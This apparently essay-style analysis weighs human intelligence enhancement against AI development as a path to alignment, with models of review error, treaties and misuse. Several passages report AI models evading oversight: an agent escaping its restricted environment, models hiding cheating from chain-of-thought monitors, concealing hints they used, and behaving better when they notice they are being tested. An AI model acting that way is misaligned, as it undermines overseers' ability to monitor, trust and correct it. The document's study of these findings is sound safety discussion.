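AI companies did slow down in 2026, but only by weeks. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI suspended the training and testing of its strongest models in September, after an AI agent got out of its restricted environment. In November Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve its security and alignment work. The leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so six weeks is a real sacrifice. An enhancement programme that took 25 years would need a delay more than 200 times as long.

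Anthropic doesn't want such a delay either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build it first. But he does want AI companies to slow down. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, he proposes a law that would make them wait 60 to 90 days before a model could create its own successor without human involvement. Anthropic has begun by trying a 14-day wait after training each model before using it for research into making the next one more capable.

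If ten generations of models separated present AI from superintelligence, and every one had to wait 90 days, the total delay would be about two and a half years. For a delay of 25 years, the law would need to apply to about 100 generations. These waiting periods could give safety researchers valuable time, but they would barely change the chance that a child conceived today grows up before superintelligence arrives.

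His proposed law would also let regulators block models above certain levels of ability until their safeguards were good enough. This power could matter much more for enhancement, because such a limit would have no fixed end date. If nobody could show that superintelligence was safe, the limit might hold for decades.

OpenAI proposed something similar on 30 November. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed, or what would happen to one that didn't.

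OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other tests, for measuring progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. This is useful for comparing models, but language models have predicted text better than people for years, including models that were plainly less intelligent than people. So perplexity alone isn't enough to measure how far an AI has moved beyond its users.

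Altman also wrote that the limits could rise "as human capabilities grow", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He didn't mention enhancement, but if the phrase refers to people's own abilities, such a limit would give AI companies a commercial reason to make people smarter, because each gain would let them release a more powerful model. If the phrase includes what people can do with AI tools, each new model would raise human capabilities by definition and help justify the next, so the limit would restrain very little.

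## Whether smarter people would make AI safer

Even if governments held AI back long enough for enhanced people to grow up and start work, those people would reduce the danger only if they were much better than today's researchers at aligning AI and didn't speed up AI development just as much. Studies of gifted children give good reason to expect smarter people to make more discoveries. There is much less evidence that smarter people know when they are wrong, and a researcher who wrongly believes that a superintelligence is safe may not be able to correct the mistake.

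### The plan for enhanced researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares set out their case in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Alignment is solvable, but present researchers are nowhere near solving it.
2. Researchers can't rely on trial and error, because one failed attempt at an aligned superintelligence could kill everyone.
3. So they must be able to tell a real solution from one that only looks right before anyone tries it, and at present they can't.
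4. People one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might be able to.
5. So humanity should raise some researchers to that level and give them years or decades to work, with AI development stopped.

Yudkowsky and Soares have the impression that nothing makes alignment impossible, but they offer no proof that it is solvable. They also warn that some scientific problems can be too hard for even the best human scientists. This is a good reason to doubt that present researchers can solve alignment, but it applies to enhanced researchers too. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, or how much smarter researchers would have to be to solve it.

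"One or two steps" beyond Einstein is also vague, because there is no reliable IQ score for Einstein or von Neumann. A gain of 50 points would take someone from an IQ of 145 to 195, a level that about one person in eight billion reaches on the usual bell curve. If strong amplification worked on already gifted people, some of them might well surpass anyone now alive.

### Telling a real solution from a false one

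Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhanced people would catch themselves rationalising and would stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. Such people would still make plenty of mistakes, but they wouldn't be systematically overconfident. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of alchemists, who for centuries thought they were close to turning lead into gold. Physicists can now do it by knocking particles out of lead atoms. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that knowing how must be a different state of mind from believing that one knows, but that the alchemists weren't careful enough to notice the difference.

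This asks a great deal of their judgement. Suppose that only a few of the alignment plans that researchers propose would work, and that a reviewer recognises a working plan 90% of the time. The reviewer also accepts some plans that would fail. If *p* is the share of plans that would work and *f* is the chance of accepting a bad one, the share of accepted plans that really work is

0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

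| Chance of accepting a bad plan | If 1% of plans would work | If 10% of plans would work |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 50% |
| 1% | 48% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 99% |

If only 1% of plans would work and a reviewer is fooled by one bad plan in ten, more than nine in ten of the plans the reviewer accepts will fail. Enhancement could make researchers harder to fool and improve the plans they review.

Using several ordinary reviewers may be an easier way to get the same improvement. If three reviewers made their mistakes independently and all had to approve a plan, they would accept only one in a thousand bad plans, and about 88% of the plans they approved would work even in the harder case. But people in the same field tend to make the same mistakes, as thousands of alchemists did. Enhanced people could have this problem too. Benson-Tilsen warns in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that an early group might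 form a close community whose members shared the same errors, while everyone else trusted them too much to object.

### What exceptional ability predicts

The best evidence on very high ability comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971 and has followed more than 5,000 gifted Americans. Ordinary school tests are too easy to show how such children differ from each other, so the researchers gave most of them the SAT, a university entrance exam for 17-year-olds, when they were about 12 or 13.

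Psychologists have long debated whether extra ability stops mattering above some threshold, often put at an IQ of about 120. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reviews fifty years of this research and finds no such threshold. It notes that the top 1% of people cover more than a third of the whole range of ability, so people who barely get into that group are very different from those at the top of it. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson, Smeets and colleagues, 2010) found that differences in ability within the top 1% at school affected careers and creative work decades later, as did interests and preferences about how to live.

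*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* partly tests whether the children with the highest scores did better only because they got into better universities and earned more advanced degrees. It covers 1,586 people from the top 1% who took the maths SAT by the age of 13 and whose careers researchers followed for more than 25 years. Among people with the same level of degree, those with higher childhood scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. The top quarter of the top 1% had about three times the bottom quarter's odds of holding a patent, according to RIOT IQ's *Is very high intelligence more beneficial than moderately high intelligence*, a commercial summary of the research.

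The gifted children achieved a lot as a group, although most of them did nothing exceptional. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* describes two groups from the study forty years on. They had 681 patents and 7,572 refereed articles between them, and 4.1% had tenure at a major research university. *When lightning strikes twice* (Makel, 2016) followed 259 people from a different programme who had been even more exceptional as children, with IQs of about 160 or more, perhaps among the highest in their cities. By the age of 40, 37% had doctorates and 9% held patents. These rates are far above the population average, but 91% of the group had never patented anything.

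Only 4.3% of Makel's group had tenure at research-intensive universities, hardly more than in the less select groups. The comparison isn't fair, because Makel's group were about ten years younger, but it suggests that many extremely able people don't become scientists.

Across people of all abilities, intelligence predicts creative achievement weakly. *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?* (Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues, 2021) pooled 117 results from 30 studies and found an average correlation of 0.16. The link was stronger for science than for the arts. Many of the studies used questionnaires that also ask about accomplishments in cooking, dance and humour, and the studies included hardly any great scientists.

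Even a correlation of 0.16 can make a considerable difference at the extremes. If intelligence and creative achievement both followed bell curves, someone with an IQ of 150 would have about a 0.5% chance of being in the top one in a thousand for creative achievement, compared with a little under 0.1% for someone of average IQ. A gain of 50 IQ points would therefore make great achievement five to six times as likely, but still very unlikely for any one person. A government that wanted a hundred great alignment researchers would have to enhance many more than a hundred people.

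Upbringing and effort matter as well. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) reports that gifted children who had more scientific clubs, courses and competitions before university were more likely to earn doctorates and patents, even after partly adjusting for their maths scores. In a separate group of top American science students, those who became leaders in their fields worked longer hours than those who didn't. None of these studies changed anyone's intelligence, so they can't show exactly how much an enhancement would add, but they give good reason to think that extra ability would help.

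### Brilliant people who were wrong

Patents and publications don't show whether someone can recognise a false solution, because a scientist with ten bad ideas and one good one can test all eleven in the laboratory and publish the one that works. But alignment researchers must pick out the good idea before the decisive test.

Yudkowsky and Soares use Einstein as their example of someone who could do this. He worked out general relativity, his theory of gravity, mostly by thinking, with very little evidence. But in 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann first published a version with the wrong equations. Einstein convinced himself that the kind of equations he had originally wanted were impossible, and defended the wrong ones for about two years. The 1913 equations gave the wrong answer for Mercury, whose orbit rotates slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had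 measured the difference at about 43 arcseconds a century, but the equations gave 18. This was one of his reasons for abandoning them in 1915, when he found the equations that physicists still use.

In 1936 Einstein wrote a paper arguing that gravitational waves don't exist. A referee found a mistake, and Einstein angrily withdrew the paper from the journal, though he reversed his conclusion before publishing it elsewhere. Detectors picked up the waves in 2015. So even the man who devised general relativity could be confidently wrong about what it implied, and it took other people and measurements to settle the question.

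Isaac Newton practised alchemy and wrote about a million words on it. Von Neumann reportedly favoured a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union around 1950, before it could build up its own arsenal. His mathematical ability gave him no obvious advantage on a question about politics and war.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that this is why they want people beyond Einstein. These examples can't refute a claim about people who don't exist yet, but they make it less likely that a step or two would be enough. If overconfidence faded quickly as people got smarter, Einstein and Newton should already have had little of it.

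Psychologists have studied the question in more ordinary people, with mixed results. In a 2013 review, Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak found that intelligence scores had very little to do with how prone people were to judge evidence by whether it favoured their own side. But in the forecasting tournaments that Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers began running in 2011, more accurate forecasters tended to score higher on reasoning tests. Short training in probability also made people more accurate, and forecasters found out within months whether they had been right. Enhanced alignment researchers might need this kind of training as much as extra IQ points, and it would be far harder to give them similar feedback.

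### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen argues for enhancement on broader grounds than Yudkowsky and Soares. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, he says he thinks making many people less intelligent would plainly not reduce the danger from AI. He also thinks it would be a strange coincidence if people already had exactly the safest level of intelligence, so he concludes that more intelligence would probably be better.

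He takes this argument from *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006), which proposed it as a way to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. One of the paper's examples is a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. The survey offered both groups the same choices of price and reliability. About 60% of the customers with the more reliable supply chose to keep it, and only 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable one. Among those with the less reliable supply, 58% chose to keep it, and only 6% chose to pay for the better one. Unless the two groups had very different tastes, many customers preferred what they had simply because they had it.

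Bostrom and Ord apply the same thinking to intelligence. Few people who oppose raising it would want to lower it, so most of them must think the present level is better than any level slightly above or below it. But for most things that can vary widely, very few levels are better than those just above and below them. People who think the present level of intelligence is one of these few therefore need to explain why.

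Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations. Evolution may have produced the best level of intelligence, but it favoured whatever spread people's genes on the savanna, where a bigger brain used food that people could seldom spare. The difficulty of changing may outweigh the benefits, which is a possible reason for the United States to keep its old units of measurement. But they point out that society would face that difficulty once and benefit from greater intelligence permanently. Enhancement may be too risky, but it could also help people deal with other risks, such as pandemics. And perhaps nobody has a duty to create smarter people who wouldn't otherwise exist, but people alive now could benefit from having them.

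To deal with the downsides of change, they also imagine that a chemical gets into the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain. Doctors offer a permanent gene therapy that makes up for the damage, and people sensibly accept it. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, so everyone will become smarter than before the accident. Hardly anyone would put the chemical back to prevent this. Something a little like this happened with lead from petrol, which lowered the IQs of many children by a few points. Nobody argues that governments should bring it back to slow down AI.

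The reversal test is much weaker when the question is only about AI. A population not intelligent enough to design advanced chips would never build superintelligence, so someone could consistently say that less intelligence would make AI *less* dangerous. They needn't want less intelligence, because it would make nearly everything else worse. Their view of AI doesn't depend on a preference for the status quo, so the test can't show that they have one. Benson-Tilsen might answer that the chips and programs already exist, and that a less intelligent population would handle them worse. This is reasonable if the remaining steps to superintelligence are easy, but if they are hard, a less intelligent population might never complete them.

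One-off harms also matter more with AI than they did in Bostrom and Ord's argument. Benson-Tilsen himself suggests that laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, and that a sudden change could stop them working for a while. People could normally put up with ten years of poor regulation in return for permanent benefits, but they would lose those benefits if someone built a dangerous superintelligence during that time.

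Bostrom and Ord admit in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes. The best level of intelligence could easily lie between an IQ of 100 and 150, even if it is unlikely to lie between 100 and 101. The philosopher Clarke (2016) argues that defenders of the status quo can explain their position in a way that Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer cases than they thought. The reversal test is therefore a fairly good argument for small gains, but it is little help in judging strong amplification.

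### Whether good outcomes need more ideas

Benson-Tilsen thinks that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones, especially where people have only one chance. Someone who wants to build a powerful AI and doesn't care whether it is safe can try many times and learn from each failure, since an AI that doesn't work harms nobody. Someone who wants a safe superintelligence may have to get it right the first time. They can't rely on trial and error, so they need more theory and foresight, and smarter people should be especially useful for that.

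In his second essay he gives the best reply to this argument himself. He doesn't believe many of the reasons for concern that he lists there, though he says that some give him real pause. One is that even if alignment needs brainpower more, capabilities research may make better use of whatever brainpower becomes available:

- **Feedback.** People who want to make AI more capable can look at what present systems do badly, try something and measure the result. Many of the important alignment problems may appear only in an AI that is already dangerous.
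- **Combining ideas.** A new training method may work with dozens of existing designs and sets of data. In alignment, progress often means finding out why an approach fails, which doesn't lead so directly to further progress.
- **Help from other fields.** Faster chips or a discovery in neuroscience can easily make some sort of AI more capable. They are less likely to help with the narrower task of making a safe one.
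- **Dividing the work.** A thousand capabilities researchers can run a thousand experiments. Alignment researchers have to understand the known obstacles first, or they will keep repeating ideas that can't work.

He compares the last of these to the P versus NP problem, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Mathematicians have proved that several families of methods can't settle it. A newcomer who doesn't know these results will probably waste years on one of those methods, so adding a thousand clever newcomers wouldn't help much.

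From this he concludes that alignment gains most from a few extremely smart people, while capabilities research also benefits from many moderately smart ones. If alignment does need the rarest minds, modest enhancement for everybody may not put it at a disadvantage, because even a small gain would increase the supply of those minds by a larger factor than the supply of ordinary AI engineers. On a bell curve, if the whole population gained 10 IQ points, the share of people above 130 would rise about fourfold, from 2.3% to 9.1%, and the share above 160 nearly fourteenfold, from about one in 32,000 to one in 2,300.

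However, Benson-Tilsen also thinks that patience, humility, sanity and a habit of looking for ways a system could fail matter more in alignment than in capabilities research. IQ tests measure these traits badly, and enhancement may not change them. By Amdahl's law, doubling a researcher's problem-solving speed wouldn't double their progress if half of the job was noticing their own mistakes. Einstein spent two years with the wrong equations, which suggests that even a genius can take a long time to notice a mistake.

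### Where the talent would go

Enhanced people would also have to choose what to work on. Benson-Tilsen expects the largest direct boost to go to theoretical AI research, but he thinks many enhanced people would be drawn to scaling up ideas that already work. Scaling pays extremely well and carries high status, so AI companies could hire them.

He notes that people have kept joining these companies despite years of public warnings. Enhanced children would grow up knowing about the same warnings and the same salaries. He expects alignment to attract less of the new talent because its benefits are spread thinly across everyone and no one in particular profits from it.

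His first essay gives several reasons for hope. Enhancement might make AGI seem less necessary for curing diseases and creating wealth, and it might also make life better for very bright children. He suspects that some people try to build AGI partly because they were bullied or bored at school and lost faith in working with others, though he says the share could be 4% or 40%. If there were many more very bright children, they could find friends at their own level and might prefer doing science together to building an AI to do it. This is hard to test, and his wide range shows that he has little evidence for it.

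He also thinks that smarter heads of AI companies would be more likely to see the danger and stop. Anyone who understands HIV will recoil from a used needle, even if they have never seen the virus, and someone who understood superintelligence well enough might similarly be afraid to build it. Developers can currently dismiss their critics as people who don't understand AI, but that would be much harder if the critics were clearly smarter than the developers and knew more about AI.

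The events of 2026 suggest that understanding the dangers of AI isn't enough to make companies stop building more powerful models. Amodei and Altman have both publicly described the dangers and called for limits, but their companies are still building such models. Neither man seems to need more intelligence to see the danger. To stop, each company would need to know that the others would stop too. Smarter people could help with that only by designing and negotiating an agreement that all the companies could trust.

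Benson-Tilsen doubts that enhancement would speed up such agreements much. People already know how to explain why AI might be dangerous. The work is slow because somebody has to do the explaining, officials have other concerns, and listeners, nearly all of whom will be unenhanced, need time to change their minds. Industry lobbyists may also gain more from enhancement than their opponents do, because they can afford to hire more enhanced people.

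He had argued in the first essay that persuasion needs ideas too, since nobody knows how to convince nearly everyone not to build AGI for a hundred years. Both could be true. A brilliant diplomat may think of a new way to check that another country is obeying a treaty, but parliaments will still take years to ratify the treaty.

### When both kinds of research speed up

A simple model shows why this slowness matters. Suppose that at the present pace, superintelligence is 40 years of research away and alignment is 60. Alignment presumably takes longer because an aligned superintelligence has to be both powerful and safe. Suppose also that governments need 30 years to agree on an enforceable treaty restricting AI research.

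| | No enhancement | All research twice as fast from now | All research twice as fast from year 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty in force | Year 30 | Year 30 | Year 30 |
| Superintelligence, without a treaty | Year 40 | Year 20 | Year 32 |
| Alignment solved | Year 60 | Year 30 | Year 42 |

Doubling the speed of both kinds of research doesn't change which finishes first, even when the dates are uncertain. If alignment has a 20% chance of finishing first, and enhancement halves both times whatever they turn out to be, the chance is still 20%. But the treaty still takes 30 years, so if the speed-up starts now, governments will finish it ten years too late instead of with ten years to spare.

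The speed-up can't start now, because enhanced researchers are decades away. If it starts in year 24, the treaty still arrives in time, but with only two years to spare.

Enhancement helps alignment overtake if it speeds up alignment research more. If it multiplies the speed of alignment research by *a* and of capabilities research by *c*, starting now, alignment finishes first only when

*a*/*c* > 60/40 = 1.5.

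In year 24, capabilities research has 16 years' worth of work left and alignment has 36, so *a*/*c* must be above 36/16, or 2.25. An advantage that would have been enough at the start may be too small by then. Benson-Tilsen's two essays differ mainly on whether *a*/*c* is even above 1, and nobody has measured the ratio.

The treaty also has to slow capabilities research enough for alignment work to finish in time. Without enhancement, 10 years of capabilities work and 30 years of alignment work remain when the treaty comes into force in year 30, so it must block at least two-thirds of capabilities research for 30 years. With enhancement from year 24, only 4 years of capabilities work and 24 years of alignment work remain. Enhancement would double the speed of both without the treaty, so the treaty must block five-sixths of capabilities research, but for only 12 years.

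So enhancement would make an effective treaty harder to enforce but shorten the time it was needed. Which effect matters more depends on how treaties usually fail. If researchers are likely to evade the rules from the start, as people evade taxes and copy films illegally, enhancement makes matters worse. If the rules work at first but governments lose interest after 15 years, enhancement could save the plan. Yudkowsky and Soares would stop frontier AI development before enhancing anyone, which is clearly the safer order in this model.

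The model understates the benefit of enhancement in one respect, because some of the work on a treaty does need new ideas. If a fifth of the work needs them and smarter people do that part twice as fast, the treaty will take 27 years instead of 30. Saving three years isn't enough to change the result when everything else speeds up at once.

### The clever people who already ignore AI risk

A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's second essay objects that intelligence does surprisingly little to make people good at strategy. If the commenter's IQ is 145, about 11 million people have a higher one, and almost none of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, are trying to reduce the danger from AI. Ten years ago one could have said that they had never thought about it, but that is less plausible now. If the commenter is right, enhancement might create harder problems without making humanity any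 better at deciding which ones to work on.

Another commenter replied that 11 million is too high because it assumes the whole world averages 100, as test-takers in rich countries do. The first commenter then used AI models to redo the estimate and got figures from 1 million to 7.5 million. None of these figures is reliable, since many countries have no good test data, but the objection is just as strong if the number is 1 million.

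Benson-Tilsen called it a good question that he was still thinking through, and guessed that he would continue to value enhancement highly. He also thought the objection made it more important to improve traits other than intelligence, through good parenting or perhaps genetics, and to give enhanced children a society in which people reason well together. This concedes that enhancement might not reduce the danger unless other things improved as well.

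But the objection also leaves out how few people of any intelligence work on AI safety. Suppose 3,000 people do, and only a tenth of them have IQs above 145. That would be 300 of the 11 million people with IQs that high, or one in 37,000. Among everyone else, the share would be about one in three million. Very intelligent people would then be about 80 times as likely as others to work on AI safety, even though hardly any of them did.

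These figures suggest that an enhancement open to everyone would be an inefficient way to recruit alignment researchers. If a million more people had IQs above 145 and made the same career choices, only about 27 would go into AI safety, and AI companies would probably hire far more of them. Those 27 could still matter if one of them had an important idea that everyone else had missed.

Yudkowsky and Soares could avoid most of this problem by enhancing people who already work on alignment, but nobody has a way to enhance adults. Genetic enhancement produces babies, who may grow up to prefer medicine, music or a job at an AI company to alignment work. Parents and governments can encourage an interest in alignment, but breeding children for one job and then making them do it would be indefensible. The genetic version of the plan therefore means enhancing many children and hoping that enough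 of them choose to help.

### Whether AI could do the work instead

AI companies hope to use AI systems as alignment researchers, which would be much faster than waiting for enhanced children to grow up. Once a company had trained a good one, it could immediately run thousands of copies. If solving alignment requires minds better than Einstein's, spending decades producing them biologically may seem perverse.

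Yudkowsky and Soares reject this for three reasons. They think an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would itself be clever enough to be dangerous. Developers also have no correct answers to train it on. And if the AI proposed a solution, nobody could check whether it was safe.

The first reason is less convincing if researchers can break the problem into smaller parts. An AI that finds bugs, runs experiments or checks a mathematical proof doesn't need to be smarter than Einstein, and METR's estimate suggests that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic considerably. But the two-rate model also applies to AI assistants. AI assistants are most useful where a computer can score the results automatically, and capabilities research has more work like that. If AI triples the speed of both kinds of research, alignment is no more likely to finish first, and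 governments lose even more time than they would with enhancement.

The lack of correct answers is a more serious problem. If developers reward an AI whenever human experts approve its alignment plans, the AI may learn to write better plans or just more convincing ones. More convincing plans would mean moving up a row in the earlier table, because reviewers would accept more of the plans that would fail. If 1% of plans work and reviewers accept 10% of the plans that would fail, an approved plan would very probably be wrong.

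But ordinary people couldn't fully check an enhanced researcher's solution either. If they could, they might not have needed the researcher. Yudkowsky and Soares rely partly on enhanced people having much the same brains and feelings as everyone else, so they would at least be trying to answer honestly. Yudkowsky and Soares also want to increase intelligence slowly, which would help because people with a small enhancement could check the work of those with slightly more.

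A similar chain might be possible with AI, with each model checked by a slightly weaker one that people already trusted. That chain would start with a system whose motives nobody understands well, whereas the human chain would start with people. In either chain, an early mistake could spread to every later step, and the government deciding whether to switch on the finished superintelligence would consist mostly of unenhanced people, who would have to rely on someone else's judgment that it was safe.

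## Whether enhanced people could be trusted, and how the tools could be misused

Governments could safely let enhanced researchers judge a superintelligence only if those researchers wanted roughly what other people want, and a high IQ doesn't guarantee that. Enhancement technologies also give power to whoever controls them, and a dictator could misuse an implant that reads or stimulates the brain.

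### Two views of enhanced people

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue roughly as follows that enhanced researchers would pose no major alignment problem:

1. The smartest people alive care about others in much the same way as everyone else.
2. Modest enhancement would leave people's brains and emotions essentially as they are.
3. So enhanced researchers would start with human values, which nobody knows how to give an AI.
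4. That leaves the ordinary problem of getting a group of people to do a job honestly, and a good institution can handle it.

The last step requires that the researchers be visibly altruistic from the start, become smarter only slowly, and work under well-designed incentives. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it is reasonable to worry about a power grab, but they would rather face that problem than an AI with inhuman drives.

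Millidge thinks people would be harder to align than AI. People already want power and status, some lie and plot very well, and those who gain power often behave worse. An AI developer can also do many things to a model that nobody can do to a person, such as read its reasoning, choose everything it learns from, pause it, and restore a version saved before something went wrong. Once one model is trustworthy, the developer can copy it, whereas every enhanced person would be different. A new training method shows results within weeks, but a genetic change meant to make people kinder would take about 20 years to test.

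He also asks what a government would do if one in ten of its enhanced citizens turned out to be plotting to seize power. A developer can retrain a model or switch it off, but the options he lists for people are execution, life in prison and brainwashing.

Millidge is least convincing about step 3. He argues that people learn most of their morals from their culture, largely through language, so a language model can learn them too. Models do understand human morality well, but an AI can know what people value without caring about it, whereas most children who grow up in a family come to care about somebody. His better point is that values change. Most past societies would have been horrified by present ones, so human brains alone don't guarantee that enhanced people's descendants will want what people want today.

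### How well developers can read an AI's mind

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets developers monitor it in a way that no employer can monitor the thinking of human staff. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to watch another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning, compared with 60% when it could see only the actions.

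However, when Baker's group penalised the model for thinking about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. The same year, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in test questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

Retraining has a similar weakness. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained the model o3 not to break rules secretly. Secret rule-breaking fell from 13% of tests to 0.4%. But the model also noticed more often that it was being tested, and it behaved better when it noticed, so part of the improvement might disappear in real use. Millidge recognises that a developer who retrains a model until the warning signs stop may have taught it to hide them instead of fixing it.

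These experiments used models from 2025, and newer ones could be easier or harder to read. But the agent that got out of its restricted environment at OpenAI in September 2026 shows that even a leading company can't always contain an agent that it can pause, because someone has to pause it in time.

AI is easier to inspect than people, as Millidge says, but inspection is much less reliable than his comparison suggests. Supervisors also have evidence about people that they lack about AI. They can judge a 40-year-old researcher by decades of past behaviour, including some when she thought nobody was watching, and can ask friends and colleagues who know her well. A new AI model may have had only a few months of testing. A dishonest researcher also can't make a million copies of herself, as a dishonest AI might.

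### How many people, and how much smarter

The two sides have different programmes in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares want a group of researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein. Millidge discusses 10 million new people a year, possibly with IQs above 300, who would soon run much of the economy and science.

Suppose 1% of people would betray a project given the chance, which is close to some estimates of how many adults are psychopaths. Suppose screening keeps out nine in ten of the potential betrayers.

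| People enhanced | Likely traitors, no screening | Likely traitors, with screening | Chance of at least one, with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 10,000 | Virtually certain |

A careful government could probably find 20 trustworthy people but could hardly find 1,000, so a larger project would need rules that stop one traitor from doing permanent damage. Screening adults is also much easier than screening embryos, because nobody can observe an embryo's character.

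The share of dangerous people in the last row, which looks the worst, is about the same as in ordinary societies, where everyone else restrains them. Variety among people helps, although Millidge counts it as a disadvantage. If there is a 1% chance that an AI model is treacherous, there is a 1% chance that all of its million copies are. Among a million enhanced people, 10,000 might be treacherous, but the other 990,000 could resist them.

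The size of the gain matters just as much. About 180 million people would have IQs above 130 if the whole world followed the usual bell curve, and there is no sign that they are especially dangerous. In a study of about 700,000 Swedish men, those who scored higher on the army's intelligence test were less likely to have been convicted of violent crime, though clever criminals may be harder to catch. In a 2019 study by Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos, students repeatedly played a game in which each player could gain by cheating but both did better in the long run by cooperating. Groups with higher reasoning scores learned to cooperate more.

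Yudkowsky and Soares want to make people smarter than Einstein, and none of this evidence covers people that intelligent. Their claim that enhancement preserves human motives is most believable for small gains in intelligence, which would help their plan least.

Benson-Tilsen lists further worries in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He compares enhanced people to a three-year-old with an adult's strength, who would be far more dangerous than one who also had an adult's self-control. The first parents to use the technology might be unusually willing to ignore rules, and might pass that attitude on. If society persecuted enhanced children, they could grow up bitter and see no reason to protect it. Society might also be worse at noticing lies from people much cleverer than its officials.

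### Persson and Savulescu's argument

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that making people smarter without making them better could be disastrous. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes their five claims, which amount to this:

1. It is much easier to do great harm than to do equally great good.
2. Science, which smarter people would speed up, lets ever smaller groups harm millions.
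3. In a huge population, a few people will want to do so unless nearly everyone becomes morally better.
4. No sufficiently powerful way to make people morally better is likely to exist soon.
5. So scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the danger until effective moral enhancement exists.

By moral enhancement they mean drugs, genetic changes or other biological methods that would strengthen people's altruism and sense of justice.

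The argument is easiest to assess with numbers. Let *N* be the number of people able to cause a catastrophe, *m* the share of them who would try in a given year, and *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds. The chance of at least one catastrophe in *t* years is

1 − (1 − *ms*)^(*Nt*).

Suppose one capable person in 100,000 would try each year and one attempt in ten would succeed.

| People able to cause a catastrophe | Chance in one year | Chance in 50 years |
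|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 99% |

A tiny share of malicious people therefore becomes a serious danger once enough people are able to cause a catastrophe. If causing one required an IQ above 160, and the whole population gained 10 points, the number of capable people, *N*, would rise nearly fourteenfold. To keep the risk the same, each capable person would have to be about fourteen times less likely to attempt an attack, or each attempt that much less likely to succeed.

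But AI could raise *N* much sooner than enhancement could. An AI system that gave expert help to anyone who asked could make millions of people more capable within a year.

### Whether harm is easier than help

John Harris, the bioethicist who quoted the five claims, calls the first "totally implausible". In 2009 a passenger named Jasper Schuringa took moments to overpower a man who was trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board, and he probably saved more people than almost any gunman has killed. A smallpox or polio vaccination takes seconds, and eradicating a disease saves lives in every later year too.

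Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, reply that hardly anyone ever gets a chance like Schuringa's. Most drivers could kill several people on any day, but they could save several only if they happened to be near people already in danger. Persson and Savulescu also compare a life to a house of cards, which collapses if someone removes one card but needs nearly all of them to stay up. They add that no good deed could match the destruction of all life on Earth, because saving the world today doesn't keep it safe tomorrow.

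Their argument is stronger here, but it doesn't settle what to do. The risk of catastrophe depends on *N*, *m* and *s* together, so halving the success rate of attacks reduces the risk as much as halving the number of people who want to attack. Persson and Savulescu concentrate on *m*. Harris relies on smarter people to reduce *s*, for example by developing a vaccine in time.

Harris also points out that moral enhancement does nothing about mistakes. He cites Martin Rees's remark that the global village will have its village idiots. If half the danger comes from accidents, even perfect moral enhancement would leave that half in place. According to *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, Persson and Savulescu also include unintended harms in their later work, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance, and blame them partly on apathy. Moral enhancement might reduce apathy, but it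 wouldn't stop a well-meaning scientist from misjudging an experiment.

Delaying cognitive enhancement also has drawbacks. Harris accuses Persson and Savulescu of wanting to hold back cognitive enhancement, and with it cures for diseases, until moral enhancement is ready. Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, adds that the faster scientific progress Persson and Savulescu fear could make moral enhancement possible. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, likewise argue that opposing cognitive enhancement would threaten the development of moral enhancement.

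Persson and Savulescu answer that they never proposed a halt. They said only that progress was worse "in one respect", and they want people to pursue both kinds of enhancement. This makes their view more reasonable but much weaker, since it no longer gives a reason to oppose making people smarter.

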